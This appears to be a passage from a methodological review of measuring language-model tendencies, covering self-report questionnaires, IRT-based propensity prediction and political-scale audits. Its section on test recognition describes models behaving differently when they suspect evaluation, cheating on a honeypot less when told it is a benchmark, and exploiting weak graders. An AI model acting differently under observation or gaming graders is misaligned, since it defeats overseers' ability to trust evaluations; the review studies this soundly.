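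Prompts can change behaviour, as the graded prompts of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did. But those prompts told the systems how to choose, while the personas described a character. The models evidently described themselves in line with that character but did not act much differently in the tasks.

### A questionnaire written for language models

One possible explanation is that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras tested this by deriving traits from the 25 models' answers to 240 statements about typical chatbot behaviour. The models answered each statement 30 times, and a factor analysis kept 100 of the statements, grouped into five tendencies. The same five appeared when he split the runs in half, and nearly all the statements stayed with their original tendency when he left out one developer at a time.

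To measure behaviour outside the test, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts that invited the behaviours without requiring them, and collected five replies to each from every model. The language-model judges rated all 2,500 replies, and the 151 human raters judged 300 of them. The table shows how closely the measures agreed across the models.

| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Human and judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected for noise |
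|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Yet the questionnaire had passed nearly all the internal checks, so those checks aren't enough on their own.

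Guardedness, which is close to refusal strictness, is the most informative case. People and judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, so the self-descriptions had a real difference to predict. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

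With only 25 models, the interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16, which leaves room for a weak relationship but not a strong one. If the true correlation were 0.8, noise in the human ratings would lower it to about 0.63, which is still far above the interval.

Verbosity is a partial exception, but its interval also includes zero. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12). It may instead track how much unrequested material a reply contains, such as disclaimers and offers of further help.

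The choice of criterion can also change the conclusion. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only the language-model judges would have called the scale valid. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04) and would not remain so after correcting for tests of all five tendencies. It is a reason to include human raters, but it doesn't prove that the judges and self-reports share a bias.

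### Self-descriptions, stated choices and actions

Both studies used probes that ask a system about itself. Other probes record a choice, and the choice can be hypothetical or real.

| Probe | Example | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "I tend to refuse risky requests." Agree or disagree? | A claim about how the system describes itself |
| Stated choice | "A user asks how to pick a lock. Would you explain or refuse?" | A claim about the option it selects in a described situation |
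| Action | "How do I pick this lock?" | A claim about how often it refuses such requests in this setting |

Self-descriptions are the right data for predicting how a system will answer users who ask about its habits. Before using them to measure behaviour, a researcher needs a validation study that finds a clear link between the self-descriptions and the behaviour. For guardedness, the best available study found no clear link.

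Stated choices are closer to behaviour, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise "what would you do" questions for being detached from situations with real consequences. A system that chooses a certain $10 over an imaginary gamble may still take large risks with a user's files. Response bias can also affect stated choices, as Meyer and colleagues found with gambles.

Observing what a model does requires the fewest assumptions, but it still supports only limited claims. If a model refuses to explain how to do something in a chat, that doesn't tell us whether it would do that thing itself as an agent with access to a computer. Psychologists often rely on self-reports because observing people is slow and expensive. With a language model, sending the actual request usually costs about as much as asking whether it would refuse, so there is little reason to rely on its self-description instead.

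### Do propensities improve predictions?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether propensities help predict which questions a system will answer correctly. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success. The baseline used ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities. The extended version also used, for each propensity, the range of levels compatible with a correct answer.

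They measured the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Hardy and colleagues called AUC. It is the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability of success than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The first test used 360 questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the accompanying text, so a system that tends to speak beyond its knowledge should do badly. The researchers prompted ten models to show a low, neutral or high level of this tendency. Adding the band for this one tendency raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

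The second test evaluated twelve models on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. It is more demanding because none of these benchmarks was designed around propensities.

| Test | Average gain in AUROC | p | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known benchmarks | 0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| A benchmark left out of training | 0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

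On an unseen benchmark, the forest put about 19 more of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer in the correct order. On known benchmarks, it put between one and two more in the correct order. The gain on the unseen benchmark is probably not due to chance in which models were chosen, but it is too small to change most decisions about a system.

The p-value also makes the result look more general than it is. It is calculated as if the twelve models were independent, but they come from four families. All twelve were also tested on the same six benchmarks, so the claim about unseen benchmarks is based on six cases, and adding more models would not change that.

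It's unclear why the gain appears only on unseen benchmarks. The 18 capability ratings may identify which known benchmark a question comes from, so the forest can learn that benchmark's success rate directly. It couldn't do this for an unseen benchmark, which would leave more of the variation in success for the propensity bands to explain. Shuffling the bands among the questions and repeating the test would show whether their content matters or whether extra variables help for some other reason.

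More importantly for validation, the added variables describe the questions, not the systems, and the forest never used a system's estimated θ. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues held out benchmarks but not systems, so the result suggests that the bands contain useful information about questions. It doesn't test whether a system with a measured risk aversion of −1 behaves differently from one at +1. A direct test would put each system's θ and the bands of new questions into the 2x2PL, predict the successes without further training, and compare these predictions with ones based on capability alone.

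### When the system recognises the test

Even a probe that records an action can mislead if the system acts differently because it recognises a test. In the 2PL, a uniform change of this kind adds a shift δ to the system's position:

P(1 in the test) = σ(a(θ + δ − b))

The equation contains the trait θ and the uniform change δ only as a sum, so the fitting program estimates θ + δ and reports it as the trait. An unaffected system whose true position is θ + δ would have the same predicted probabilities, and therefore the same residuals, fit indices and standard errors. So a person-fit check can catch a system that changes its behaviour on only some probes, but it mostly misses a uniform change.

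Suppose a system has a strictness of −0.5 in ordinary use and δ is 1.5, so its strictness in the test is 1.0. It refuses a request with a = 1.5 and b = 0 about 82% of the time in the test but only 32% of the time in ordinary use. Adding probes would narrow the interval around 1.0 without moving it towards −0.5. If every system had the same δ, the predicted refusal rates would be wrong but the ranking of systems would still be correct. If δ differs between systems, the ranking can be wrong too.

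OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reports more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than in GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Those scores fit either no change or worse behaviour in ordinary use with a larger δ, though Mowshowitz favours a pessimistic reading.

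A system can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the system believes it is being tested. Only a failure of invariance produces a δ. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. A high percentage could reflect many trivial changes or a few serious ones.

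Counting explicit remarks about being in a test would be even less informative. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario, and warns that during training metagaming may stop appearing legibly in a model's written reasoning.

To estimate δ, a researcher can vary the cues and keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On the Rasch scale, these are shifts of 1.9 and 0.16 logits.

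The experiment is tentative and covers a single environment with an unusually blatant cue. It also measures only the effect of the added line. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test without the line, the difference between the test and ordinary use could be larger than 1.9. Two other results suggest that the honeypot score doesn't generalise well. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the whole honeypot benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice judged that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often.

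Test awareness can also distort the validation study. If a system recognises both the questionnaire and the criterion task as tests, the two will agree partly because δ affects both. Suppose θ and δ are independent and have equal variance across systems. Two noise-free tests that both trigger δ would then correlate perfectly with each other, but each would correlate at only 0.71 with behaviour in ordinary use.

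Low rates of bad behaviour therefore can't reassure anyone until they are explained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, argues that a large drop in undesirable tendencies in future models could even increase concern, because the models may have learned to evade detection. It says that ordinary testing before release can't determine whether this has happened, because that would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

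The best criterion is behaviour recorded during ordinary use, which developers can often observe but outside researchers usually can't. Researchers without such records can ask the same probes in three versions, one with a cue that suggests a test, one with a cue that suggests real use and one with no cue, and report the score for each. If the scores differ, the report should state which condition produced the published θ.

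## A worked audit of language models on US political scales

Political scientists have decades of votes and survey answers from people, so researchers can place AI systems on the same scales as legislators, judges and voters. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 31 language models this way, and a 2026 revision raised the number to 43. The study is a good test case because it uses three scales and reports enough detail to check most of the steps described so far.

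Each system had to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a Supreme Court justice and an ordinary voter.

| Role | What the system answered | People on the same scale | Scaling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 1,221 bills | 1,327 members of Congress | W-NOMINATE |
| Justice | 1,749 cases | 16 justices | One-dimensional Bayesian ideal-point model |
| Voter | 46 survey questions | 60,000 survey respondents | Principal components |

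W-NOMINATE is a version of Poole and Rosenthal's method for roll-call votes. The court model uses the conservative justice Antonin Scalia and the liberal justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as anchors, and gives each position a 95% interval. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the survey answers that varies most between respondents. In the 2025 version, this sum accounted for 32% of the variation in voters' answers.

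The systems' positions depended on the comparison group. In the 2025 version, they fell between the two parties in Congress on the main dimension. On a second dimension, which usually reflects civil rights, the median system was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Most systems fell between the liberal and conservative justices. Compared with voters, they were clearly on the left. Even the most conservative systems were to the left of the average woman in the survey, and GPT-4o was to the left of the average strong Democrat.

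These results don't necessarily conflict. Legislators are more polarised than voters, so a position between the parties in Congress could still be liberal among voters. But the order of the systems also differs between the results, and a different zero or unit can't explain that.

### One trait or three

GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative systems as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE moves the other way. Neither reversal would occur if all three scales accurately measured one stable trait.

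Two reversals among 43 systems are weak evidence alone. If we count a system as reversed when it is in the top fifth of one ranking and the bottom fifth of the other, unrelated rankings would produce three or four reversals on average. Rankings correlated at 0.5 would produce 0.7 on average, so two wouldn't be very surprising. The rank correlation across all the systems would be far more informative than the most striking cases.

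GLM 5 Turbo's reversal may also be a problem of missing answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the voter instruction, this system took a side under both wordings on fewer than 19% of the questions. Its scores on single issues are also erratic. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, it scores −1.23 on government spending, the lowest of any system, and 1.92 on immigration, the highest. An average of such extremes is a poor guide to how the system would answer another question. Phi 3.5 MoE took a side on 89% of the questions, so its reversal is harder to dismiss, although it also scores 1.45 on police and −0.65 on climate.

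The design changes both the role and the questions, so a real change of position could come from either. A system may behave differently when it plays a senator, or bills may measure something that survey questions don't. Asking the 46 survey questions in all three roles would separate these explanations. If GLM 5 Turbo became conservative on the same questions when it played a legislator, the role would explain the change.

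Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar gap in Switzerland without assigning the models roles. Sixty-six language models answered a voter questionnaire, and eight leading ones also voted on 48 real referendums after reading the government's summary. The eight agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them were closest to centrist parties on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire correlated at −0.25 with its direction on the referendums, but with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.55, which doesn't rule out a moderate positive link. The shift from left to centre is better supported because agreement moved in the same direction for all eight.

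### What a middle position can mean

A system can land in the middle of a scale without holding moderate views. To measure how much the systems' votes scatter, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each vote as +1 if it matched the majority of Republicans and −1 if it matched the majority of Democrats, then calculated the variance. For legislators and justices, they coded whether the person voted with his or her own side. If a respondent sides with the Republicans on a share p of the votes, the variance is

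4p(1 − p)

It is 0 for a perfect partisan and 1 for an even split. Solving for p turns the published medians into shares.

| | Median variance | Implied split between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |
| Language models on bills | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Justices | 0.30 | 92 to 8 |
| Language models on cases | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |

The systems split about evenly on cases, but on bills the typical system sided with one party almost four times as often as with the other. Aldahoul and colleagues incorrectly describe the systems as split about evenly on both.

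Very different respondents could produce a variance of 0.99. A consistent moderate would split its votes evenly, siding with the conservatives on cases where they ask for little and with the liberals on the rest. So would a system with strong but opposing views on different subjects, or one that tossed a coin or always chose the first option. The variance depends only on the total, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

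An ideal-point model can distinguish a moderate from a system that answers at random if the analyst checks how well the model fits each system's votes, as well as the estimated position. Suppose half the cases have b = −1 and half have b = 1, all with a = 3, and a conservative vote is coded 1. A moderate at θ = 0 votes conservative on nearly all of the first half and liberal on nearly all of the second, and the model gives each of these votes a probability of 0.95. A system that tosses a coin also gets a θ near 0, but the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives its votes is only 0.21, lower than the 0.50 from treating both votes as equally likely in every case. Reporting this figure for each system would show which middle positions describe the system's votes well.

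The 95% intervals don't provide this check. If all 1,749 cases had discrimination a = 1.5 and were located at the system's position, the interval would be about ±0.06 whether the system was a moderate or answered by coin toss.

Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that votes scatter because the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious. If so, the middle positions on these two scales mostly show that the systems failed to identify that direction. As a control, people could read the same short descriptions. If they can't identify which party supported a bill either, the probe is uninformative in this format.

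A response habit can also make a model look moderate when it isn't. In the Swiss study, Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 referendums. It rejected 21 of the 23 proposals where a yes was progressive and 16 of the 17 where a yes was conservative. Scored by direction, it made 22 conservative choices out of 40, which looks like a centrist's record. Barmettler interprets the rejections as an aversion to change, though a general habit of answering "no" would produce the same votes.

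The panel can also distort the court scale. In the 2025 version, Aldahoul and colleagues scaled nine justices together with 31 systems, so the systems supplied most of the votes that determined each case's parameters. If many of those votes were unrelated to ideology, they would flatten the response curves and make the justices' positions less precise as well. Estimating the parameters from the justices alone would prevent this, but each case's estimates would then rest on at most nine votes.

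### Two poor measures of inconsistency

The systems' answers to the survey questions were less scattered. Their variance averaged 0.60, close to the 0.61 for strong partisans and well below the 0.79 for the median voter. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the systems are about as consistent as strong partisans.

But this variance again depends only on the share of conservative answers, so it adds little information beyond the position. A system that gives 18% conservative answers has a variance of 0.59, no matter which questions those are, and it would automatically count as more consistent if it moved further left.

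For three language models, Aldahoul and colleagues also tested the base version, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. The variance was 1.00 for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.63 for the finished version. The figures were 0.97 and 0.67 for Falcon 3, and 0.77 and 0.57 for Llama 3.1 70B. The base version of Qwen split its answers evenly. A perfect moderate would do the same, and so would a system that can't reliably follow the instruction.

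The second measure comes from a 2PL fitted to the same 46 questions. In the 2025 version, Aldahoul and colleagues took a large standard error of θ as a sign of inconsistency. In the revision they use 1/SE, so a small standard error now counts as inconsistent. They explain the reversal by noting that the questions give the most information about people in the middle of the scale.

This explanation is correct, and it is also why neither version works. With fixed probes, the standard error depends on where the system falls on the scale and how much information the probes provide there. Suppose all 46 questions have a = 1.5 and b = 0.

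| System | Questions answered | SE | 1/SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At θ = 0, answers in a sensible order | 46 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| At θ = 0, answers at random | 46 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| At θ = −2 | 46 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| At θ = 0, refuses most questions | 9 | 0.44 | 2.2 |

The first two systems get the same value because the 2PL uses only the weighted count of their answers. The last row shows a worse problem, because a system that refuses 37 questions looks as consistent as a committed liberal. The revision describes systems with a low 1/SE as "well-located", although their positions are the least precise. A person-fit statistic such as l_z, which compares each answer with the prediction for that question, is a much better measure of inconsistency.

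### Systems that answered "Neither"

Aldahoul and colleagues excluded some systems from the voter scale because those systems mostly answered "Neither". The table of positions by issue omits four systems because of frequent refusals, unstable answers or a preference for one answer position. Two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never took a side on both the original and the reworded versions of the same question.

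Excluding the systems that answered "Neither" is reasonable, because a handful of answers is too few to estimate a position, but it affects the study's main conclusion. Aldahoul and colleagues distinguish three ways for a voter to be moderate: holding moderate opinions, holding no opinions, or holding extreme opinions that offset each other. They conclude that language models are mostly of the third kind. But the exclusion removes the clearest examples of the second kind before the comparison begins, so the conclusion applies only to systems that pick a side. Giving refusal its own score, as Wachter and colleagues did, would keep the excluded systems in the study.

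The other two excluded systems, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral Nemo, show what can happen without such a filter. In the 2025 version, Llama 3.2 1B was the most conservative system on the court scale and one of the two most conservative as a voter. But when Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answer options, its survey answers were no more consistent than chance, so its conservatism as a voter probably came from the order of the options.

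### What rewording changed

To test the voter scale, Aldahoul and colleagues changed the instruction and measured how often each system gave the same answer as before. They used Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed share of identical answers, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a system supports half the proposals in both versions, p_e is 0.5, so a κ of 0.7 means that 85% of its answers stayed the same and about seven of the 46 changed.

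| Change to the instruction | Average κ, 33 systems that kept answering | Average κ, all systems | Questions where systems took a side both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewordings of the voter role | 0.77 | 0.67 | 87% |
| No request to pretend | 0.72 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Answer "as an LLM" | 0.62 | 0.53 | 74% |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that their main results are broadly robust to prompt design. This seems right for the general liberal lean, since a few changed answers per system won't make a group of liberal systems conservative. Some systems are also very stable, such as GPT-4o, whose κ was 0.96 for the rewordings and 0.82 when it answered as an LLM.

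The evidence is weaker for the position of a single system. The 33 systems in the first column all took a side on at least half of the questions in every version, which leaves out those that responded to a new instruction by refusing. GLM 5 Turbo and Phi 3.5 MoE were both left out, so the more favourable averages don't support either reversal. Answers can also change when a system rarely refuses. GPT-5.4 took a side on 98% of the questions as an LLM, but its κ on those was only 0.49, meaning roughly a quarter of its answers changed.

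κ also ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a system gives nine conservative answers out of 46, and seven answers change. If all seven become conservative, its Rasch position moves from −1.41 to −0.63 (with every b at 0). If four become conservative and three become liberal, it moves only to −1.28. κ could be much the same in both cases. Calculating a separate θ for each wording would show the difference, and the spread of these positions would estimate σ_u, the standard deviation of the wording effect.

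*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) supports the stricter reading. It tested eight open-weight language models in 14 languages and found that wording, language, answer format and elicitation method could all change a model's political coordinates. Aldahoul and colleagues found high agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt (a median κ above 0.95 in the 2025 version), but that does not measure agreement across different wordings.

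### Replayed conversations and live ones

As an outside check, Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and sent the opening questions to five other systems. Three language-model judges classified each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral without being given the name of the system that wrote it. The table covers the 883 conversations that all three judges rated. The net lean is the percentage of liberal replies minus the percentage of conservative ones.

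| System | Neutral replies | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 81% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64% | +23.5 |

This is a much better criterion than another questionnaire, because the questions came from users and no system had to role-play. Every system leaned liberal, which agrees with the voter scale. But most replies were neutral, so the extreme positions on single issues show up much less in ordinary use.

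The check doesn't test whether the scale ranks systems correctly. Testing that would require correlating voter scores with conversational lean across many systems, and the survey tables don't include Qwen3 32B or Grok 4.1 Fast. Aldahoul and colleagues accept that the agreement is in overall direction, not on every issue.

The judges are another weakness. Their agreement was low, with an average κ of 0.38. They were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also supplied replies, although Aldahoul and colleagues say that the judges come from laboratories that supplied none. If judges tend to rate their own developer's style as neutral, the order in the table could be affected. Human ratings of a sample would help detect this.

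A second outside test measured whether the systems influence people. In the 2025 version, participants who discussed a policy with a chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's own answer. The effects were largest for immigration and police, where the chatbots were Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral Nemo. Both were later excluded from the survey scale, along with the two Geminis.

The revision repeated the experiment with 1,523 new participants. For each topic, Aldahoul and colleagues chose systems with strongly liberal or conservative scores, then either let them talk naturally or told them to argue a side. The systems that argued a side clearly moved opinions. Those that talked naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points), and their conversations ended on the side predicted by the scale only 50% of the time. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that the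 topic scores carry over into conversation. This doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because people may not be swayed by neutral information.

### Do scales built on people hold for language models?

Placing people and AI systems on one scale assumes measurement invariance, which means that a person and a system with the same θ have the same chance of giving each answer. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* argues that researchers must test this assumption before interpreting the scores. Its two reasons for doubt are that the item parameters come from a human population to which language models don't belong, and that the trait may describe regularities in human life that have no counterpart in a language model.

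Its worked example uses a personality item about being inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained 6% of the variation.

The example is limited evidence because all 100 runs came from one system. A stable trait would hardly vary between those runs, so the loading could be low even if language models differed greatly in open-mindedness. A fairer test would compare many different systems with many people.

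Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies in which factor models based on people were a poor fit for language models' answers to personality questionnaires. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found more mixed results for language models that imitate particular people. Given only demographic information, two of four language models reproduced the human grouping of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so only after one openness question was removed, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had problems with openness and with four agreeableness questions. The removed question and the four agreeableness questions are all reverse-keyed, which suggests response bias. Even the successful cases passed only the weakest test of invariance, which isn't enough to compare scores.

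The political scales raise the same issue, which we can check using the published positions. The next table compares the median voter with the median of the 39 systems scored on the 2022 survey. Again, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican.

| Issue | Median voter | Median system |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 |
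| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The median system is to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare but level with the median voter on abortion and guns. If one left–right trait worked the same way for language models and voters, systems to the left of the median voter overall should be to the left on every issue. Aldahoul and colleagues compare such mixtures to the inconsistent views of ordinary voters, but voters' inconsistencies differ from person to person, whereas many systems share this pattern. Thirty-two of the 39 have exactly the same healthcare score. Either some questions work differently for language models, or more than one trait is needed to describe the systems. The evidence is limited because each issue has only a few questions, so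 one answer can change a score substantially.

Other researchers estimate the scale from people alone and then add the systems. This keeps the systems from distorting the scale but relies even more heavily on invariance. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) learned how votes relate to expert ratings of parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, then applied the result unchanged to language models. When they left out one party at a time, the votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings. They conclude that the systems' coordinates are directly comparable with those of the parties, but their check shows only that the method works for another party, not that it works for a language model.

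Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. Didenko and colleagues note that a well-known index of human values fails the test across cultures, and that its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the requirement. If human surveys had to meet it in full, researchers would have to abandon many international comparisons. A workable compromise is to find the questions that work differently for people and systems, rescore everyone without them, and see which positions change. With about 40 systems, this would reveal only large differences.

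### Positions tied to a role

Aldahoul and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They write that their scores describe "role-conditioned behavioral regularities, not latent beliefs", and that different instructions can shift them. On this view, the reversals aren't errors, since a model such as GLM 5 Turbo can be conservative as a legislator and liberal as a voter.

The defence works for claims that name the role, such as "When told to answer this survey as a US voter, GPT-4o answers like a strong Democrat." This claim doesn't assume that the model believes its answers, and other researchers can repeat the test. The defence doesn't justify a middle position that comes from scattered votes, because those votes show no consistent pattern. Invariance is also still needed, because "like a strong Democrat" compares a system with people.

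It also limits what the study can show about language models in general. Its title calls them "often politically extreme" without mentioning a role, and few users ask a chatbot to pretend to be a Supreme Court justice. The replayed conversations are more relevant to what users will read than any of the three scales, and most of the replies in them were neutral.
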